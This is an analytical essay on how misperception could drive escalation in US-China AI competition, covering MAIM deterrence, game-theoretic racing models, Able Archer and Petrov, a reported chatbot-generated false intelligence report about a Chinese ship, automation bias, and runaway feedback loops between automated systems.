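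With better protection, the 10 percent chance no longer exceeds anyone's threshold, so the chain stops at once. If an attack did not weaken a country's ability to retaliate, its rival would gain nothing by striking first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes nuclear deterrence this way, on the assumption that each side can safely retaliate but cannot safely strike first.

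Real leaders rarely reason through four rounds, and they don't know how many governments of each type exist. The example shows how fear can grow from a small beginning, but not how often it does.

### Fear of an attack and fear of a lead

In the example, B strikes because it thinks A is about to strike, which makes the attack preemptive. In a preventive attack, B strikes because it expects A to become too strong later, even though it does not expect A to attack now.

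Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that preventive attack is the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the AI models themselves, or the people who build and finance them. The attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, assassination, or sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it. Mueller adds that preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

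Suppose B thinks A's data centre in the valley has a probability *p* of producing a decisive lead. B values life under such a lead at −10, life without it at 10, and attacking now at −2. Waiting has an expected value of 10 − 20*p*, so attacking is better once *p* is above 60 percent. A could calm a preemptive fear by visibly standing down its forces, but that would do little here because B is worried about what A might do with the computers in two years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when states will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

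One side's fear of being dominated can also make the other side fear an attack, which gives it a reason to strike preemptively. Suppose A has no wish to dominate anyone, but thinks it more than 40 percent likely that B's estimate of *p* has passed 60 percent. With the values in the first example, A should then strike first. The war would have started with B's overestimate of a computing project, though neither side planned it.

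B might also choose not to attack even if it believes that A will win the race. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to follow closely behind the United States, steal or copy what American companies achieve, and use it better. If so, an attack on American laboratories could hurt China's own plans. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

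### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some analysts want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with a training run and could go as far as destroying a data centre. If every state expects this, none should attempt the bid.

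Hendrycks and colleagues also present MAIM as a prediction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so states will act to stop it.

MAIM would require very good intelligence on both sides. B would have to distinguish an ordinary expansion of A's data centre from a bid for dominance, early enough to stop it, and know which computers to disable. A would have to believe that B could do this and that B would not attack if A held back. Otherwise A would gain nothing from restraint. If a training run failed, A would need to know whether someone had sabotaged it and, if so, whether it was B.

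Even good intelligence could produce many mistakes. Suppose A has a 5 percent chance of making a bid in any year, and B detects 90 percent of bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, B would detect 45 of 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms. Only 32 percent of its alarms would be genuine, so if B responded to every alarm with sabotage, about two in three attacks would hit A when it had kept to the rules.

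Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal soon after it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they feared that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated and extended their criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for attacking, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The threat might even lead a state to speed up its AI development, since it could block an attack if it reached superintelligence first.

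The point about hundreds of targets is weaker if the danger comes from one training run at a few sites, because B would then need to disable only those sites. Whether that would work depends on how concentrated the most advanced work is and whether A has kept copies of the model elsewhere.

Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the nuclear peace because states knew that the victim of a first strike could still retaliate, whereas MAIM works only if a first strike on an AI project would succeed. If sabotage is that effective, a state may be tempted to use it even against a rival that has made no bid for dominance.

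Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have published a response to critics of MAIM. MAIM is easiest to defend as a prediction that states would sabotage a threatening project whatever their official doctrine. If that is right, discussing the rules openly might at least make their behaviour more predictable. A vague threshold doesn't rule out deterrence either. Mueller observes that an explicit red line can let an opponent safely come right up to it, while a less precise threat might keep the opponent further away.

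But Mazarr doubts the prediction. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one state could gain complete dominance. Most reports he has seen say that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If they do, an American threat of sabotage could strengthen a fear that is now weak. The critics seem to me to have the better argument on intelligence gathering in particular, since even testers with direct access to a model can produce widely different estimates of its ability.

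### What the formal models assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so a mistaken belief about the rival doesn't change the state's best choice. In a Stag Hunt, the same mistaken belief can determine whether there is peace or war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI competition, partly because a race would also raise the risk of catastrophe for the winner.

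*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because they can punish each other for cheating. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

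Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about such risks in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, and the model includes no attack on the rival. In this model, the winner takes everything, the loser gets almost nothing, and a failed deployment ruins both.

Suppose that deploying now has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 200. The side that deploys can expect 60 − 80 = −20, so it would be better off if nobody deployed. But if its rival is about to deploy on the same terms, waiting is worth 0 − 80 = −80, so deploying first is better by 60. If each side would lose 2,000 in the disaster instead, the two figures become −740 and −800, and the difference is still 60. The loss from the disaster cancels out because both sides suffer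 it whichever one deploys.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything. An agreement to share the prize would remove the region. So would a large enough liability for whoever deploys, though it is hard to see who could collect it from a nuclear power.

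An earlier RAND model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives the opposite result. According to Tan, cooperation in that model becomes stable when the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Abraham and colleagues study states that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan assumes that a race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating. If A would wait as long as B waited, B could compare its expected loss of 20 with the present situation, and a worse disaster would give B more reason to hold back. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to deploy will reason as Tan's players do, even if the rival was willing to wait.

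RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that, until AGI arrives, repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of punishment weakens as they believe AGI is getting closer. For example, if a state gains 3 units at once by cheating and loses 1 unit for each month of punishment, it comes out ahead when AGI is less than three months away. A state that wrongly thinks AGI is imminent may therefore abandon an agreement that would otherwise have held.

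People under pressure may not behave like the players in these models, which is one reason to run simulations. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. The designers also want to learn how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND reports initial observations and hypotheses from the early sessions. These can suggest what to study next, but a few sessions cannot establish how likely real leaders are to attack.

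### Does the lead have to be real?

James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To undo it, AGI would have to let a state destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in one strike or defend itself almost perfectly against a nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time, without being able to test the whole operation first. If the strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent.

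The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and sending its launchers to randomly chosen locations. If missile defences became almost perfect, it could deliver weapons by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let another country safely conquer North Korea.

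Mueller is more concerned with what leaders believe. A government that expects a rival's AGI to threaten its survival may attack even if the expectation is false. Companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the technology to an insecure rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about Fearon's argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

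Fearon and Mueller disagree less than it seems. Fearon thinks even a leader who believed a first strike would succeed probably wouldn't launch one in cold blood. He considers reciprocal fear in an intense crisis the more likely danger. Mueller thinks the obvious damage from a major war will continue to deter one, and worries more about small or deniable attacks that escalate.

Past behaviour partly supports both of them. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States responded to the imaginary missile gap by building missiles, not by attacking the Soviet Union. Fear of a rival's future strength can lead to an attack, but the threat of nuclear retaliation has so far been a powerful deterrent. That threat gives much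 less protection against a cyberattack on a training run, which the victim may be unable to trace and would be unlikely to answer with nuclear weapons.

### Able Archer 83

Many writers cite the autumn of 1983 as a case in which unfounded fear of an attack nearly led to nuclear war. Since 1981, under Operation RYaN, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. NATO was also about to station new American missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Then in November, during an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

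According to American documents released in 2021, Soviet commanders put air force units on alert and ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but recommended against raising the American alert level. Both the exercise and the Soviet alert then ended.

Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and took the fear much more seriously, warning that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles used records from the Soviet Union's allies to argue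 in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

The reports from Operation RYaN do not settle the matter. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues sent Moscow the alarming signs it had asked for, even though they did not believe them. The alert is also ambiguous, because frightened leaders would have ordered one, but so might cautious commanders who wanted to be ready in case an exercise was cover for an attack.

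If Soviet leaders were badly frightened, the episode supports the idea that a harmless action can bring a rival close to a preemptive attack. If they were not, it shows that leaders can watch an alarming exercise, take precautions and still judge correctly that no attack is coming. Perroots's decision matters either way, because an American alert would have given Soviet commanders a real military preparation to interpret. He did not know how worried they were, so he was partly lucky. We can learn less about AI competition from this case, because Soviet commanders in 1983 were watching for an attack within days, while the main fear in AI competition is of a rival's future lead.

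### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. In a later podcast, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says countries may act unpredictably because so much depends on expectations about the future, which leaves room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears".

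The earlier examples show why resilience could help. When better protection cut B's loss from an enemy's first strike from −10 to −6, B's threshold for striking rose from 40 to 67 percent. If A protects itself too, B gains less by striking first. If that gain falls from 6 to 3, B's threshold rises to 78 percent. Resilience can also weaken the preventive motive. If A's lead would leave B with −4 instead of −10, B would attack only if it thought a decisive lead more than 86 percent likely, up from 60 percent.

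Mazarr recommends a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He would add formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence about its progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits that promises alone would do little while the United States and China trust each other so little.

Resilience is expensive, and a government has to pay for it before knowing whether an attack will come. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make their work less efficient unless they see a need for them.

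The strategy also conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. A state cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible and also reassure rivals that they could disable them. Mueller considers most protective measures fairly unthreatening because they add little ability to attack. But some that Mazarr lists, such as hiding and dispersing computers, would make it harder for a rival to see what the computers are doing. If country A moved part of its data centre underground for safety, analysts in B who had already mistaken an ordinary fence for a sign of military work would probably misread the move too.

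## When AI interprets the rival's actions for people

The analysts in country B misread the data centre in the valley without using AI. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI for part of this work, to sort images, summarise intercepted messages and suggest what a rival is doing. A mistake in its output can lead an official to believe something false about the rival. AI also makes a rival's actions harder to interpret. When a drone acts with little human control, the other side has to work out whether anyone intended the act.

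### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an alarming intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. CNN made the story public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

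Ynetnews sets out the steps in CNN's account. Some information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that its central claim came from a chatbot. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

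This account depends on four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going or what it was really carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

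Outsiders can't judge how bad the error was without knowing what the cargo was. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, or it may have misjudged an industrial part that would have puzzled a human expert too. One source said the false report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about how China would have reacted. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* also exaggerated the claim, describing nuclear arms on board when the intelligence report described only components.

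Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also cites press accounts of an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform allegedly used outdated geographical data. That would be a different kind of failure, because a system can reason correctly from outdated data and still be wrong. The letter is not independent confirmation of either incident.

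### How the format hid the mistake

The chatbot's mistake could have stopped with the analyst, because anyone reading a chatbot's answer has at least some reason to suspect that it is invented. After the second use of AI, officers no longer had that clue, because the document they received looked like the ones trained analysts write after checking their evidence.

Suppose that officers have found standard reports to be right 95 percent of the time, and that they will board a ship if they are at least 90 percent sure of its cargo. Suppose also that unchecked chatbot findings about cargo are right only 70 percent of the time. If one of these findings appears in a standard report, an officer who knows its source would ask for confirmation. An officer who sees only the familiar format would order the boarding, assuming that the finding is as reliable as earlier reports prepared by people.

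A chatbot that combines sources can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a public shipping record and an intercepted message independently point to nuclear components, together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. But a chatbot may read one ambiguous phrase as a reference to nuclear components and then interpret everything else to fit that reading, and the finished summary can look identical in both cases. The analyst who treated three related computing clusters as three separate pieces of evidence made the same double-counting error.

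The claim was also easy to believe because it matched what officers already feared. The United States was at war with a country it had vowed to keep from getting nuclear weapons, and the chatbot had reported nuclear components on a ship in the region. Officers would probably have questioned the chatbot more if it had reported a cargo they had no reason to expect.

People have made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. The United States declined to apologise, and people in China still resent it. If American forces had boarded another Chinese ship in 2026 and found nothing, officials in Beijing could have cited the *Yinhe* as a reason to treat the error as a pretext.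 If the United States had then blamed a chatbot, that might have sounded like an excuse.

A person stopped the boarding by going back to the evidence behind the report. The reason for that check is not public. If commanders always review the evidence before they board a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. But if the check happened only because one officer felt uneasy, a similar error could get through next time. Ynetnews reports that the US military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and that one source said this was not an isolated case.

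The scale of use makes this more worrying. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false report that somebody was ready to act on, there would be dozens of such reports. Nobody has published the real rate, and the analyst may have used a different tool.

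### Why Petrov doubted the warning

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet watch officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when his screens showed one American missile launch and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

He later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He also knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, showed nothing, although any missiles would not yet have been within its range.

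The first reason is good Bayesian reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on such a night was 1 in 1,000, that only 1 percent of real attacks would begin with a handful of missiles, and that the system falsely displayed a handful on 1 night in 1,000. Over a million such nights, there would be about 10 real attacks that looked like this and 999 false alarms, so a warning like this would have about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. Petrov was far less certain that the alarm was false, and put the odds at fifty-fifty in a BBC interview published in 2013, *Stanislav Petrov: The Man Who May Have Saved the World*.

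Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. His decision kept a false alarm from reaching people who would have had only minutes to judge it.

The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship were in a worse position than Petrov to doubt what they were told. Petrov knew that he was looking at a machine's output, knew its weaknesses, and had a second instrument to consult. He could also see that the claim on his screen was strange. The officers in 2026 had a plausible claim in a document that concealed its origin. Their one advantage over him was that a cargo ship is slow, so they could postpone the boarding without losing much.

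### How far people defer to machines

Automation bias is psychologists' term for trusting a machine's output more than one should. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others worked without it. The participants without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

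A follow-up by the same researchers, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the case of the Chinese ship, an analyst who expects to defend a finding in person has a reason to read the manifest again.

Deferring to an automated system can kill people in combat. Horowitz cites the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one case the system classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile, the crew fired, and both airmen died. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and too little training in spotting false alarms.

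The broadest test in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each participant knew about AI and how much they had used it.

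People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and the participants' confidence in their own ability. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an officer more likely to trust it too much, if it teaches what the tools can do but leaves out how they fail.

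These were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Military officers have more training and more to lose, though the Patriot case suggests that training doesn't always prevent errors. Aircraft identification also has a definite answer, whereas an analyst who asks a chatbot what a rival intends may never find out whether the reply was right.

More recent research concerns chatbots, which give fluent explanations. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking a language model's results and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, chatbots that tended to agree with users made them falsely confident and more entrenched in their existing views. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks a leading question could easily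 receive a well-written confirmation. Defense One also quotes a concern that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from following the gut feelings that help them spot rare exceptions. Petrov was guided partly by such a feeling.

All this makes it less reassuring to have "a human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve what the machine proposes. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 5 percent of its reports, and a reviewer who examines a report carefully catches half of these errors. Examining every report brings the rate down to 2.5 percent. If the reviewer examines only one report in five and approves the rest on trust, the rate falls only to 4.5 percent, yet the procedure looks the same from outside because a person still approves every report.

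### When the rival's machine acts

In 2019 Gregory Allen, then at CNAS, reported on his conversations with Chinese officials about military AI. One official described how a drone might set off an escalation that nobody wanted. Allen explained the reasoning in The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*. One side could send an autonomous drone into disputed airspace because no pilot is at risk, and the other could shoot it down for the same reason. Each side sees its own act as minor, but "there's no agreed framework on what message is being sent".

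In Allen's example, a drone fires a warning shot near some soldiers. They may take it as an automatic reaction to their movement or as a decision by an enemy commander, and they have no obvious way to find out which it was. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. The same drone could be flying under remote control one day and under its own software the next.

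Suppose country A's drone fires on a patrol boat from country B. A commander may have ordered the shot, or may have approved general rules that the software applied in a way nobody foresaw. The software may have malfunctioned, or a third party may have taken control of it. A will want to call the shot a malfunction whether it really was one or A ordered it and now regrets it, so B learns almost nothing from the explanation. A government might even choose to attack through autonomous systems so that it can use this excuse.

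Experience with remotely piloted drones is more encouraging. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found the same tendency in experimental games, where national security professionals escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Chinese officials may therefore worry too much about drones being shot down. But neither case provides much evidence about an autonomous system that kills someone, where the observer must also decide whom to blame.

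RAND explored such situations in a wargame that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented states in a future East Asian crisis in which AI and autonomous weapons were common. They changed the autonomy settings of their forces to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because a state shows commitment by putting its own people in danger.

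One wargame cannot show how often real crises would go the same way. A player who hands control to a machine wants the opponent to know, but a real opponent could not see the setting. The state would have to announce it, and such an announcement is easy to fake. The opponent might back down unnecessarily because it believed a false announcement, or dismiss a true one and move into range of weapons that could fire without human approval.

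Some evidence suggests that people take announced automation seriously. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, reports survey experiments with members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. Respondents tended to find a threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system rather than human leaders would carry it out. People usually doubt that a leader would choose nuclear war, and automation appears to take that choice away from the leader.

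So an aggressor could have a reason to automate, even though doing so is extremely dangerous. Suppose an automated system has a 0.1 percent chance each day of mistaking something harmless for the event that triggers a launch. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 3 percent, with no one like Petrov to question the alarm. The respondents could take the automation in their written scenario as given, but real leaders would first have to decide whether the system existed. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, a system that most accounts say could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

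### Less time to think

Shorter decision times make it harder to catch a machine's mistake or find out what a rival's machine was doing. An officer with an hour can read the original manifest, or telephone the other side and ask whether it ordered the shot, but an officer with a minute has to accept or reject the warning as it stands. Horowitz adds that pressure pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgement and away from slower reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2.

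The time left for judgement in a missile attack is roughly:

time for judgement = time until impact − time to detect and confirm − time to carry out the response

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detection takes 8 minutes and the response 10, leaders have 12 minutes to think. If AI cuts detection to 3 minutes, they have 17. Horowitz argues that this extra time could make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

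But the rival can take those minutes away. If it deploys missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, leaders with AI have 2 minutes left. Leaders without it are 3 minutes short, so they would have to decide before confirming the attack or authorize local commanders in advance to respond. Armed forces also want AI in conventional war so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. If each side speeds up in response to the other, both have less time for judgement, although neither wanted a crisis it could not control.

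Horowitz expects governments to differ in how much they automate nuclear warning and response. A state has little reason to automate if it is confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because it can wait before responding. It will be more tempted if it fears losing its forces or leaders within minutes. Measures that protect a weak rival's ability to retaliate could therefore also keep people involved in its decisions.

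### How AI could reduce misreading

Human analysts get tired or angry and miss things in large volumes of data, and AI could help catch many of their errors. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces will rush to automate nuclear warning, because commanders want reliable weapons that stay under their control. Many of the frightening scenarios assume that states will neglect both reliability and control.

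AI could also correct errors caused by ignorance of the other side. In the interview with The Verge, Allen said that the Chinese officials he met understood American thinking on autonomous warfare well, while American officials often knew less about China's, partly because many Chinese policy documents never appear in English. Machine translation can now produce a readable version in minutes. Even a rough translation leaves an American analyst better informed than no translation at all, though it won't settle what an official phrase implies.

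In the case of the ship, more careful use of the same technology might have helped. The analyst could have asked the chatbot for every passage that supported the nuclear claim and for innocent explanations of the cargo, then checked the answers against the manifest. The report could have marked which statements came from the chatbot. These steps take time, though, and several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is adding to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

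Missile warning is a harder case because there have been no large nuclear attacks for a system to learn from. Developers have to train it on simulated attacks, and they cannot tell from a good score on simulations how the system would treat an odd reflection from a cloud.

Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which they trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their trust comes to match its real performance. During the trust gap, an officer who ignores a good system may miss its evidence that an alarm is false. Even so, Horowitz suggests a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. But an officer who doubts every alarm will also use some of the available minutes doubting a real one.

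## When automated systems respond to each other

When one side's software responds directly to the other's, no officer interprets the rival's action first or can delay the response if a warning seems doubtful. The two systems may respond to each other many times before anyone looks at what they are doing. No one has documented a war that began this way. The evidence comes from markets, where pricing and trading programs have reacted to each other for years, and from simulations in which language models play the leaders of rival states.

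### A biology book for $23 million

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a small and unusually clear case. A researcher in Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. By reloading the page repeatedly, Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules from the prices alone.

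Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This is the loop gain. Because it was above 1, the prices grew by about 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed it down to $134.97. If bordeebook's price had started at about $135, it would have needed 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks, to reach the peak.

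Each seller's pricing rule made sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen thinks bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. If a rival had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's program would have set its own at $127.06 and left it there. Testing the program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the combination of the two rules.

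Each program read the other's price correctly. The mistake was to use that price as a guide to the book's value, when it mostly reflected the seller's own earlier price. Officials in country A made a similar mistake when they took B's computing centre as independent evidence of hostility.

An upper limit in either program would have ended the spiral. Starting from $134.97, a $200 limit in bordeebook's software would have stopped the rise in the second round. A bookseller loses almost nothing by setting such a limit, but the same remedy is harder to apply between armed forces. A country whose defences stop responding at a fixed level could lose a great deal if its rival's defences keep responding.

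### Speed and delay

The time each round takes determines how long people have to notice that an exchange is growing.

Suppose two countries run automated cyber defences that probe any network that probes them, and each answers 10 probes with 12. Each full round then multiplies the number of probes by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which is the loop gain. If a round takes one second, 10 probes become more than a million in 32 seconds. If people approve the responses and a round takes ten minutes, the same growth takes over five hours, and someone will probably call a colleague about it in that time.

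Delay can also cause trouble when neither side is trying to outdo the other. Suppose A and B each use software to keep as many drones over a disputed strait as the other has. A has 10 and B has 20. If each system reads the other's number and both adjust at the same moment, A goes to 20 and B goes to 10, and they swap again in every later round. If B's system waits until A's has moved, both stay at 20. When the systems adjust simultaneously, officers on each side would repeatedly see the rival send in more drones just as their own side withdrew, which would look much like an attempt to exploit restraint.

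### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A much faster loop occurred in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the two US market regulators, begins its account at 2:32, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already nervous market. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index, and the company wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Its selling program targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

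High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and seldom hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell too, often to each other. In one period of about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to regulators' findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

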